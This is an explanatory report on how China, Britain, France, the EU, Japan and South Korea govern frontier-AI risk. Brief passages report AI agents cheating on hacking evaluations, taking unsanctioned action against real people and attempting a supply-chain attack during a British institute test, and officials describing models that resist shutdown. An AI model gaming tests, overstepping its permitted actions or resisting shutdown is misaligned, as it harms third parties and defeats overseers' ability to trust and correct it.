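### What companies promise and publish

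In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a set of safety commitments. The AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, organised the pledge. Signatories promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data and support research on frontier risks. In February 2026, 13 companies signed another pledge, this one about AI agents.

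Fewer Chinese companies signed the international pledge agreed in Seoul in 2024 than signed the domestic one. The Seoul pledge asks developers to define the level of risk at which they would act. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign it at first, and 01.AI and MiniMax followed in February 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent signed only the domestic pledge.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia tried to supply the missing thresholds in a framework they published in July 2025. If a model crosses a "yellow line", an early warning, developers should strengthen safeguards and restrict who can use it. If it crosses a "red line", they should suspend its development or use. The laboratory tested models for dangers such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication. No model had crossed a red line, but most had crossed the yellow line for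 their ability to persuade and manipulate people.

The framework is not binding, and the models have become more dangerous since. In May 2026, Concordia's own monitoring project found that protection against misuse was improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, the project's risk scores had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

Chinese companies publish very little about their own safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 (3.6%) had published safety results for that specific model, and only nine had them by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The percentage is a little harsh because it gives old and minor models the same weight as a company's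 most powerful one, but it is so low that a better count probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

Companies may also test more than they publish. SCSP cites a report that DeepSeek evaluates its models for frontier risks without releasing the results. Outsiders can't check such tests. SCSP thinks the companies worry more about breaking content rules, which could threaten their business immediately, than about a future catastrophe.

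Z.ai made a bigger sacrifice in August 2026 by delaying the public release of the weights of its GLM-5.3 model, the numbers that anyone needs to run and alter it. It gave only vetted partners access to the model's most sensitive hacking abilities. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). The delay gave defenders time to fix their software, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai admitted it would have no control over how people modified the model once the weights were public.

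Open release is a particular difficulty for China because many of the best open models are Chinese. Fu Ying has defended open models by arguing that more people can find their faults, though she concedes that they may be easier to misuse. Her argument works for ordinary software bugs, where the developer can issue a fix, but less well for a dangerous model, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

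### Talks with the United States

American and Chinese officials held formal talks about AI risk in May 2024. Later that year the two governments agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. They then held no formal talks on AI risk for two years. When Xi met Trump in late 2025, he spoke of "good prospects for cooperation" on AI, but the American side didn't acknowledge discussing it, according to AI Safety in China.

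Three meetings between the presidents in 2026 restarted the process:

- **Beijing, May.** The two sides agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists, while the Chinese announcement gave no details.
- **Washington, September.** The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.
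- **Shenzhen, November.** The two presidents discussed human control of military AI, but disputes over chips and export controls remained, as Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports.

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the dialogue would involve sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other (AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). A quick message through the alert channel explaining the malfunction might stop the victim from retaliating, if the victim believed it.

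Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). "Involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a whole campaign in advance.

The American and Chinese governments still disagree about who should make international rules. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). China wants the United Nations at the centre of any global system. Neither government wants to slow AI development. In September, when Dario Amodei and other American executives called for a slower pace, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and Chinese state media called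 it a "Cold War playbook".

### Sincere concern or diplomacy

Observers disagree about whether China's warnings are sincere. MIRI's (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute) *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements that support international rules. McGuire, by contrast, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and wants the United States to combine narrow talks with maximum pressure over chips. In ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026), some contributors expect Chinese engagement to be "performative cover", while others see growing attention to risk.

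The Chinese government's public statements can't show whether it is worried about AI risk, because it would have reason to make them either way. Joining international discussions gives China a say in the rules and makes it look responsible. Singer and colleagues think the wish to join these discussions was probably the government's main reason for backing CnAISDA, though they consider its leading experts genuinely worried. An institution with a diplomatic purpose can still be useful to those experts, because it gives them a reason to talk to officials.

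Actions at home are better evidence. TC260 released Framework 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than waiting for the UN meetings a week later. Sheehan and Singer take this timing, and the standards that followed the first version, as a sign that the main audience was Chinese. Setting up a safety working group and expanding a technical benchmark also do little to impress foreigners. If the report about DeepSeek's tests is right, the company did not publish them, so they have no value as propaganda.

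The sceptics' strongest point is that the government hasn't given up anything large to prevent a catastrophe. It has binding rules on political content but no similar requirement for frontier safety tests, and it keeps pushing companies to adopt AI faster.

China's rejection of a slowdown is only weak evidence that its officials are unconcerned about AI risk. Amodei's proposal began with democratic countries and aimed partly to keep authoritarian states from building advanced AI first. Even a Chinese official who was very worried about losing control of AI could refuse terms that seemed designed to preserve an American lead. China's support for UN rules is also weak evidence of concern, because China gives up little by supporting them while American companies are ahead.

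The Chinese government probably does sincerely want to control AI, partly for its own political survival, and will pay for research, standards and talks to do so. It hasn't yet shown that it would accept slower AI progress, and it may not have decided whether it would. In May 2026, a ChinaTalk discussion, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, described safety as rising on the agenda among officials who "haven't made up their mind".

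### Did optimism make a difference?

Public optimism didn't prevent elite concern about AI in China. Between 2022 and 2026, the Chinese public became more hopeful about AI, while Chinese officials went from expressing a general wish for human control to describing models that resist shutdown. This is evidence against the idea that optimism makes elites dismiss AI risk.

The spread of concern better fits the idea that people become alarmed when they believe AI will be powerful. Yao is afraid because he expects AI to become far stronger than people. CAICT gave loss of control a low priority because it thought such systems were a long way off. TC260's warnings became sharper after AI agents started to misbehave in ways researchers could observe.

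Chinese worries about AI risk don't seem to have required transhumanism. The foreign contacts that Singer and colleagues describe were mostly with scientists, governments and safety organisations, and the first Chinese worries came several years before the 2023 statements. But those worries weren't wholly independent of the Western debate, since the Center for AI Safety's statement and the British summit both drew on arguments that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had helped to spread.

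Optimism could still have hindered safety by removing public pressure. Chinese regulators acted within weeks of the fatal Xiaomi crash, but no comparable group of citizens is demanding protection from runaway AI, so officials can ignore that danger without political consequences. This effect is probably modest, because Americans are far more worried about AI and still have no binding federal law on frontier AI.

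For officials, the main obstacles to acting on AI risk are the fear of falling behind and the need for economic growth. Neither requires optimism about technology. An official can expect AI to be dangerous and still speed it up if he thinks a weak China would be in even greater danger. Singer and colleagues expect that a major AI accident could quickly shift the government's attention from promoting innovation to managing risk. Officials would then have existing frameworks and experts to draw on, but they would still have to build a national body that could test a dangerous model and stop its release.

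## Britain, France and the European Union

In Jungherr and colleagues' survey, the British and French publics were about equally worried that unchecked AI could threaten humanity. But Britain's leaders set up the first state institute for testing frontier AI, while France's concentrated on building a national AI industry. The European Union wrote duties for AI developers into law.

### From Oxford and Cambridge to Bletchley Park

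British academics studied human extinction long before ministers took an interest. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Its first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had worked at the Oxford institute. DeepMind had been building AI in London since 2010.

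At first the British government paid little attention to catastrophic risk from AI. In March 2023 it published a "pro-innovation" policy that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. Within eight months it hosted a summit on catastrophic risk. A few people did much to bring about this change. In April the technology investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". In June he put Hogarth in charge of a £100 million taskforce on the most advanced models.

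Think tanks were making similar proposals. The Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former prime minister, wanted a national laboratory called Sentinel to test and control advanced AI. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, quotes its hope that Sentinel would become the "brain" of both a British and an international regulator.

Sunak's advisers Matt Clifford and Henry de Zoete helped prepare the summit, which was held at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the declaration on frontier AI, and leading companies agreed to let governments test new models. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The UK government wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that it didn't want Britain or the world to be "caught off guard" by progress in AI. The institute, since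 renamed the AI Security Institute, says that by February 2024 it had hired leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, taken on 23 new researchers and started testing models before release.

Public worry can't explain much of Britain's response to AI. Worry rose in many countries in 2023, but few governments responded as Britain's did. British worries are also largely about risks other than those the government's AI Security Institute studies. The institute tests whether models can help make weapons or escape human control, which does little for someone afraid of redundancy. In *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), a survey of 2,000 people by The Policy Institute at King's College London, 41% said they were afraid of AI and 69% were worried about the economic impact of job losses. Public worry probably made it easier for the government to win support for its AI summit, but the idea for the summit didn't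 come from that worry.

The expert network is a better explanation, though it had existed for years without persuading a government to act. It gained influence after ChatGPT made powerful AI seem plausible and a prime minister took an interest. Economic interest helps explain the form the policy took. Sunak told the technology industry that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation, and a voluntary testing scheme let him claim that role without deterring investors.

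### From "safety" to "security"

Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the companies that make the most powerful models, but soon put growth first. In January 2025 the new government adopted an AI Opportunities Action Plan written by Clifford, who had helped organise the Bletchley summit. He evidently took catastrophic risk seriously but also wanted AI in every public service.

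On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance dismissed safety worries in Paris, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the same announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government introduced a new team on criminal misuse and an agreement with Anthropic to look for ways AI could help the economy.

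Observers disagreed about what had changed. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, called it a significant change of approach. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that he was disappointed by a turn towards national security. Hogarth, the AI Security Institute's chair, had said in the announcement that its focus had been on security from the start. The AI Now Institute objected in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* that frontier models have security flaws of their own, so using them in defence could make a country less safe.

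As the critics said, the institute would no longer work on bias, but it kept working on loss of control. Kyle (2025) told Parliament's science committee that the new name better reflected work on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), he also mentioned the "risks of tomorrow" and cited the international AI safety report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A month later the institute set out its approach to technical solutions for loss of control. In February 2026 it announced 60 grants for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, from a fund that had reached £27 million.

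Ministers did change their argument for the institute. Kyle's statement, on UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) page, presents reducing risk as a condition for growth. This argument supports paying for testing, because a disaster would put people off AI, but it gives little reason to delay a profitable model whose dangers are uncertain.

### The institute's work and its limits

The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In October 2026 the chancellor announced another £120 million for it, nearly twice its annual budget (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The same package included a biosecurity laboratory supported by up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain is therefore accepting large gifts from companies whose products it tests, which could make officials reluctant to offend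 them.

In 2026, the institute found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking abilities. During one routine test, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. The institute later studied why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (breaking into a target through software it relies on). It has since tightened the security of its test systems. The incident shows that AI agents are hard to contain, even for specialists who know they are testing something dangerous.

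The institute's researchers can report such behaviour but can't stop a company from releasing a model. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether the institute would get binding powers, the minister answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. Voluntary arrangements keep companies cooperative, which matters because most of them are American and could respond to tougher rules by giving Britain less access. But voluntary arrangements also let companies refuse to cooperate, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse.

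In September 2026 more than 70 members of the two houses of Parliament, including 15 former ministers, backed a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban the development of superintelligence in Britain. The government opposed the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The signatories are only about one in twenty members of Parliament, but they come from several parties.

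The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since become much more outspoken. On 30 November he told MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", as Self reports in *Burnham* (2026). He called for countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and wants an agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He said he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He also said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office in July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

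Burnham was relying on a letter from the institute, dated 29 November. The institute's director is now Henry de Zoete, who advised Sunak on AI in 2023. He and his colleague Nate Burnikell wrote that they were "highly uncertain", but that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also warned that clear evidence of AI rapidly improving itself might come only after the process had begun.

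The people around Burnham are further evidence that a small network was important. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also advise the government's AI taskforce on security. She had worked on AI governance at Bostrom's Oxford institute and then at OpenAI. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024, but its ideas had already reached Downing Street. The network only partly explains Burnham's speech, because he was also responding to a cyberattack that had disrupted the work and pensions department the week before. He said AI had helped to carry out the attack.

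### France's national champion

French AI policy grew out of leaders' fear of depending on American and Chinese technology. In 2018 President Emmanuel Macron announced €1.5 billion for AI, following a report by the mathematician Cédric Villani. This fitted an older vision of the future in which the French state guides national technologies, as it did with nuclear reactors and high-speed trains. That vision predates the AI policy by decades, so it deserves some weight as a cultural explanation. But it was engineers and officials who held it, and the French public remained unenthusiastic about AI.

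French officials had a domestic AI company to protect after three French researchers who had worked at DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Cédric O, a former digital minister, became an adviser with a stake in the company. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding EU rules for the large models that companies like Mistral make, and proposed codes of conduct instead. In December, Macron complained that Europe was choosing to regulate things it would no longer produce or invent.

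France hadn't always taken this position. In the first half of 2022, when it chaired the talks between member states, it circulated a draft that put duties on general-purpose AI. The chair has to look for compromises, so the draft may not have reflected France's own wishes. Still, France became much more hostile to such rules after it had a company that would have to follow them. Britain had less to protect, because Google had owned DeepMind since 2014.

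France also had an expert network, with different views from Britain's. In 2023 the government appointed an AI advisory commission whose members included Cédric O, Mistral's chief executive Arthur Mensch and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. It recommended spending about €5 billion a year for five years.

LeCun shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. Bengio and Hinton now warn that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun has called such fears "preposterously ridiculous". He argues that language models understand the physical world too poorly to reason and plan well, so dangerous AI is still far away. He also thinks intelligence brings no desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe by improving it step by step, as they did with jet engines.

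The jet engine comparison doesn't cover a failure that nobody survives. LeCun's point about planning has also become harder to defend since agents carried out a sustained attack during a British test. Even so, he was a respected scientist telling ministers the danger was remote, and they already had economic reasons to hope it was. It is hard to say how much he changed their minds. His scepticism isn't especially French, since he has spent most of his career in the United States and Bengio was born in Paris.

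### The Paris summit and France's institute

France hosted the third summit in the Bletchley series on 10 and 11 February 2025 and renamed it the AI Action Summit. The main subjects were investment, jobs, energy and public uses of AI. Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in France, much of it foreign money for data centres, and advertised the country's plentiful nuclear electricity. Bengio's safety report, published less than two weeks earlier, had little visible effect on the outcome. Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity".

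Around 60 countries signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* took the refusal as a hint that Britain would follow America towards growth without much regulation. The British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. Computing's interpretation is only partly convincing, because a government that wanted tougher language on dangerous AI could also have made the second complaint.

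France set up its own evaluation body, INESIA, just before the summit. According to LNE (2025), the national testing laboratory, it brings together four existing organisations:

- ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency;
- Inria, the national institute for computer science;
- LNE itself, which had already carried out more than 1,500 AI evaluations;
- PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms.

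Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) describes INESIA's job as bringing together existing bodies. This makes INESIA more like China's association than Britain's institute, which has its own large staff. A network costs little and can draw on its members' expertise, but they all have other work to do.

French ministers presented INESIA mainly as a way to build trust. A dossier from the French government's *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025) listed it, along with public discussions in "AI cafés", among the ways to "tame" AI. The dossier called INESIA a first in Europe, although Britain's institute was 15 months older. It also quoted Georges Bernanos, whose book *France Against the Robots* (1947) attacked the civilisation of machines. France has strong traditions of both distrusting and building technology,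 so "French culture" could explain either restraining AI or promoting it.

Five months later the French government launched a plan to spread AI through business. In *Le plan pour diffuser l'IA dans toutes les entreprises* (2025), the prime minister praised the country's more than 1,000 AI start-ups and said he wanted France to be one of the leaders in AI.

By 2026 some French experts were paying more attention to dangerous AI. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, the government's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, wrote in *IA et cybersécurité* (2026) that reactions ranged from "panic to denial". The council treated the model as a new stage in the old contest between attackers and defenders. Barichella (2026) argues for limits that would keep people in control in *Révolution des technologies de l'intelligence artificielle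 à l'horizon 2035*, a study for the Institut Jacques Delors.

Economic interest best explains French policy. It accounts for the opposition to EU rules, the summit's shift towards investment and the modest evaluation body. The expert network supplied arguments for policies that ministers already had reasons to adopt.

### The precautionary principle

De Zoete and Burnikell's letter is close to a precautionary argument, because they thought a danger deserved attention before anyone could prove it. The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

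Andreessen attacked a stronger version of the precautionary principle, which requires proof that a technology is safe before it is used. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out that this version would forbid almost everything, since delaying a medicine can also kill people. His objection doesn't apply to the Rio version, which only stops governments from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction.

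The precautionary principle has been in the EU's treaties since the 1990s, as part of environmental policy. In 2000 the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, explained how to apply it in other areas too. It said officials should first assess the risk scientifically. Any measures should be proportionate, take account of the costs and benefits of acting and of doing nothing, and change as the evidence improves.

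Europe's tradition of precautionary regulation is fairly recent. The political scientist David Vogel found that American rules on health and environmental risks were often stricter than European ones until about 1990, when the positions began to reverse. France added the precautionary principle to its constitution in 2005, for environmental damage, but later resisted precautionary rules for large AI models.

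### What the AI Act asks of the most capable models

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI by its use, banning some uses, such as scoring citizens' social behaviour, and setting strict conditions for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants. The draft had no special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different jobs. Negotiators added them in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the gap obvious. The Commission's precautionary habits alone therefore hadn't led it to regulate frontier AI.

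The Act singles out models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) times the pieces of text, called tokens, in its training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

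6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴,

which is just under the threshold. Doubling the number of parameters would take it well over. The threshold is easy to apply but crude, because better methods can make a smaller model just as dangerous. The Commission can therefore also designate models below it.

Companies that offer such models in the EU have to:

- test them, including by trying to make them misbehave;
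- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office;
- protect the model and its equipment against theft and attack.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. It lists loss of control as a risk they must examine, along with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, while Meta refused.

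Members of the same expert network also helped draft the EU's code. Bengio led one of the drafting groups, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped set up Britain's institute, was one of his deputies. Europe had a law to contain the duties because of its legal tradition, but people who already worried about catastrophe helped decide what those duties were.

The main gap is that these rules apply to models on the European market. A company that keeps a model for its own research outside Europe may largely escape them, and the British institute thinks risks now emerge earlier, during development.

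### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the EU's digital laws, after years of complaints that regulation was holding back European companies. The part on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | After the Omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
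| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI for making sexual images without consent | None | December 2026 |

The law firm CMS attributes the delays to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. This is a fair explanation, since companies can't easily follow standards that haven't been written. But economic pressure probably mattered too, because the EU could have finished the standards sooner and it also eased requirements for some businesses.

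The postponed rules mostly concern jobs, credit, policing and similar uses. They matter a great deal to someone refused a loan by a faulty program, but they do little to prevent a catastrophe. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the amendment for a broad pause. The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the Office is now the only supervisor of most systems whose developer also made the underlying model.

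Economic interest therefore led the EU to delay the rules that affect the most European businesses, but not those for frontier AI, which apply to a handful of mostly American companies. In August 2026, on the Act's original timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine those companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Britain's institute has a larger technical staff and early access to models, but it cannot fine companies.

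## Japan and South Korea

South Koreans are more hopeful about AI than the Japanese are, yet writers who explain attitudes to AI by national culture often choose Japan as their example. Many people conclude that the Japanese welcome machines that Westerners fear, because Japan's native religion, Shinto, recognises spirits in animals, trees and objects, and because the country's most famous fictional robot is a hero. Shinto can't explain South Koreans' greater hopefulness, since they don't practise it.

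### The animism explanation

MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*, an essay by a Japanese author, attributes the difference to religion and the history of slavery. Shinto doesn't treat humans as special, and spirits live in rocks, tools and homes, so robots join a world that people already share with other things. Jews and Christians, by contrast, set humans apart from nature. The West also practised slavery on an industrial scale, and the essay suggests that the masters' fear of revolt now feeds the fear of robots. Osamu Tezuka, creator of the robot boy Astro Boy, said "it's all one" to explain why Japanese people accept robots along with insects and rocks.

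This explanation is most plausible if it doesn't require anyone to believe that robots have souls. Someone who has seen temples hold memorial services for worn-out needles and grew up with robot heroes on television may simply find a talking machine less creepy.

In *Robot Companions*, Fabio Gygi first disputes the historical account of Shinto. Scholars know very little about early Shinto, and Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s did much to shape the picture of it as an ancient, peaceful nature religion. The evidence from modern Japan is also weaker than it looks. In the early 1980s many factories held consecration ceremonies for new robots, but the ceremonies stopped as robots became common. If the workers had believed that robots had spirits, they would have kept blessing new ones. Some scholars cite a robot priest at a Yokohama cemetery as an example of Shinto, but the robot was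 Buddhist, and the people responsible for it stressed that it never forgot an anniversary and that the service was free.

Gygi also argues that talk of "techno-animism" repeats the Japanese government's own attempt to brand the country as a robot kingdom. Jennifer Robertson, an anthropologist who had earlier given the Shinto explanation herself, has studied this promotion in the most detail. She told Daniel White that robots are so expensive to develop that they reflect the values of the state and the companies that pay for them. She added that most consumer robots were one-off prototypes, and that their makers heavily edited and sped up the videos that impressed foreigners.

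One of Robertson's examples is Innovation 25, a 2007 government programme that described a fictional family living with a household robot in 2025. Kovacic writes in *An Anthropology of the Japanese Robot* that Robertson thinks such policies weren't socially innovative, because they kept traditional ideas about gender and the family.

Šabanović (2014) found that Japanese robotics researchers also invoked culture to justify their work and help people accept it. Gray (2026) heard researchers mention Shinto, Buddhism and friendly cartoon robots, but treats these as ways particular groups explain themselves rather than as one Japanese worldview. In *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, Katsuno and White similarly treat engineers' attempts to give robots "heart" (*kokoro*) as a political way of marking Japan as different. These appeals to culture may well win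 acceptance for robots, so the studies don't show that the cultural story has no effect.

Japan also has a practical reason to want robots. Its working-age population fell from about 87 million in 1995 to about 74 million in 2024, and Robertson argues that many politicians preferred robots to immigrants. But the number of robots in a country is weak evidence about its religion. In 2023, South Korea had 1,012 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers and Japan had 419, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

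The argument from fiction depends on which stories one picks. Tezuka also wrote a volume of *Phoenix* in which computers govern the last human cities, quarrel, and destroy humanity in a nuclear war, and American children grew up with friendly robots like R2-D2. Animism isn't necessarily comforting either, because a thing with a spirit can have a will of its own. In medieval Japanese tales, old tools come to life and take revenge on the people who threw them away.

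### Calm or indifference

Surveys also don't show the unusual enthusiasm for AI in Japan that animism is supposed to explain. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (Frimpong, 2024) attributes Japan's "positive perception of AI" to the place of robots in everyday life. But only half of Ipsos' Japanese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, and the 16% of Japanese respondents who told Pew they were mainly excited about it matches the median for the 25 countries surveyed. The Japanese stand out only for being less worried than most. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* describes public attitudes as pessimistic compared with those in other Asian countries, and cites an OECD report that found much more scepticism about generative AI in Japan than in the rest of Asia.

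Poushter and colleagues found that around half of Japanese adults had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India, so ignorance doesn't explain this attitude. But in a Japanese government survey for the 2024 financial year, only about 27% of people had used generative AI, compared with 69% in the United States and 81% in China. That looks more like indifference than calm, since calm people who expected to benefit would probably have tried it.

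This is now changing quickly. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) shows that ChatGPT and Gemini each gained 15.5 percentage points in their share of Japanese users in a year, and that trust rose with use. Shinto can't have caused the change, because it was already part of Japanese culture before the change began.

### Society 5.0 and the 2025 law

Japanese officials have been much more ambitious than the public. In 2016 the government adopted "Society 5.0" as its vision of the future, a successor to the hunting, farming, industrial and information societies. Sensors would collect data from the physical world, and AI would analyse it and send the results back to people and machines. In an ageing village, for example, the system might detect a rise in a resident's blood pressure, book a remote appointment and send a driverless bus if the resident needed to go to hospital. The government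 presents this as a "human-centred" society that combines economic growth with solutions to social problems.

Japan's Society 5.0 is close to techno-utopianism, and the government's related Moonshot research programme is close to transhumanism. Moonshot's first goal, adopted in 2020, is to free people from the limits of "body, brain, space, and time" by 2050. Officials and scientists wrote these plans, and the surveys show little sign that the public shares their excitement.

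Japan's AI promotion law, passed in May 2025, is light on regulation. It set up an AI headquarters under the prime minister, requires a national plan and asks companies to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate when AI violates people's rights and can advise companies, but the law contains no fines and no special duties for frontier AI. The official summary justified the law on the grounds that Japan lagged in developing and using AI and that many citizens were anxious about it. The government was therefore trying to reassure the public so that people would use AI more.

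The Japan AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024, before Japan passed its AI law. It is part of a government technology agency and brings several ministries together, but it can't order companies to do anything. Its 2024 guide to evaluating AI lists ten things to check, including toxic output, fairness, privacy, security and dangerous uses, but not loss of control.

Japan has gone further in international documents. As chair of the G7 group of rich democracies in 2023, it led the work on a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI. The code mentions biological and nuclear weapons, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

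Some Japanese experts do discuss the risk of an AI catastrophe. The AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa spent years promoting human-like AI modelled on the brain, and later helped found the AI Alignment Network in Tokyo. He argues that people may be unable to control a superintelligence and should prepare to live alongside it. Like Good and Yudkowsky, he takes the danger seriously because he expects the technology to work. But his group is small, and the law and the institute's guide mostly cover more immediate harms.

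### South Korea's habit of catching up

South Korea became rich under a developmental state, in which officials choose industries and push companies to catch up with foreign rivals. From the 1960s the government gave favoured firms cheap credit and expected them to export in return. It later did much the same for telecommunications. A popular slogan in the 1990s was that the country had industrialised late but should lead in information technology. Kim (2023), in *Traveling AI-essentialism and national AI strategies*, calls this outlook "technological developmentalism".

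The same habit shaped the country's response to AI. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in Seoul. Two days after the match ended, the government announced a plan to spend about 1 trillion won on AI over five years.

South Korea now aims much higher. In October 2026 the science ministry redirected its national model project towards beating the open models of Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba (박, 2026, *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다*). Officials also fear losing access to foreign AI. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that Ha Jung-woo, a senior presidential adviser on AI, cited American export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in June as a reason to keep building AI at home.

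When American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, South Korea's deputy prime minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, refused. He said that slowing down is a completely different matter for a country that is still catching up (박, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*). But he also wanted brakes that work. The distinction makes economic sense, since a country that is behind loses ground if it stops. It is less convincing as an argument about danger, because a powerful model can do as much harm whether or not its maker leads the field.

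The South Korean public broadly agrees with the government. In Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026), 74% of South Korean respondents were excited about AI, and Pew found in 2025 that a smaller share of people there were mainly concerned about AI than in any other country it surveyed. But in S&P Global's survey, two-thirds of online adults in South Korea felt that AI could take their job, a larger share than in China or the United States. The country's history of successfully catching up with others may explain why people expect it to gain from AI even when they fear for their own jobs.

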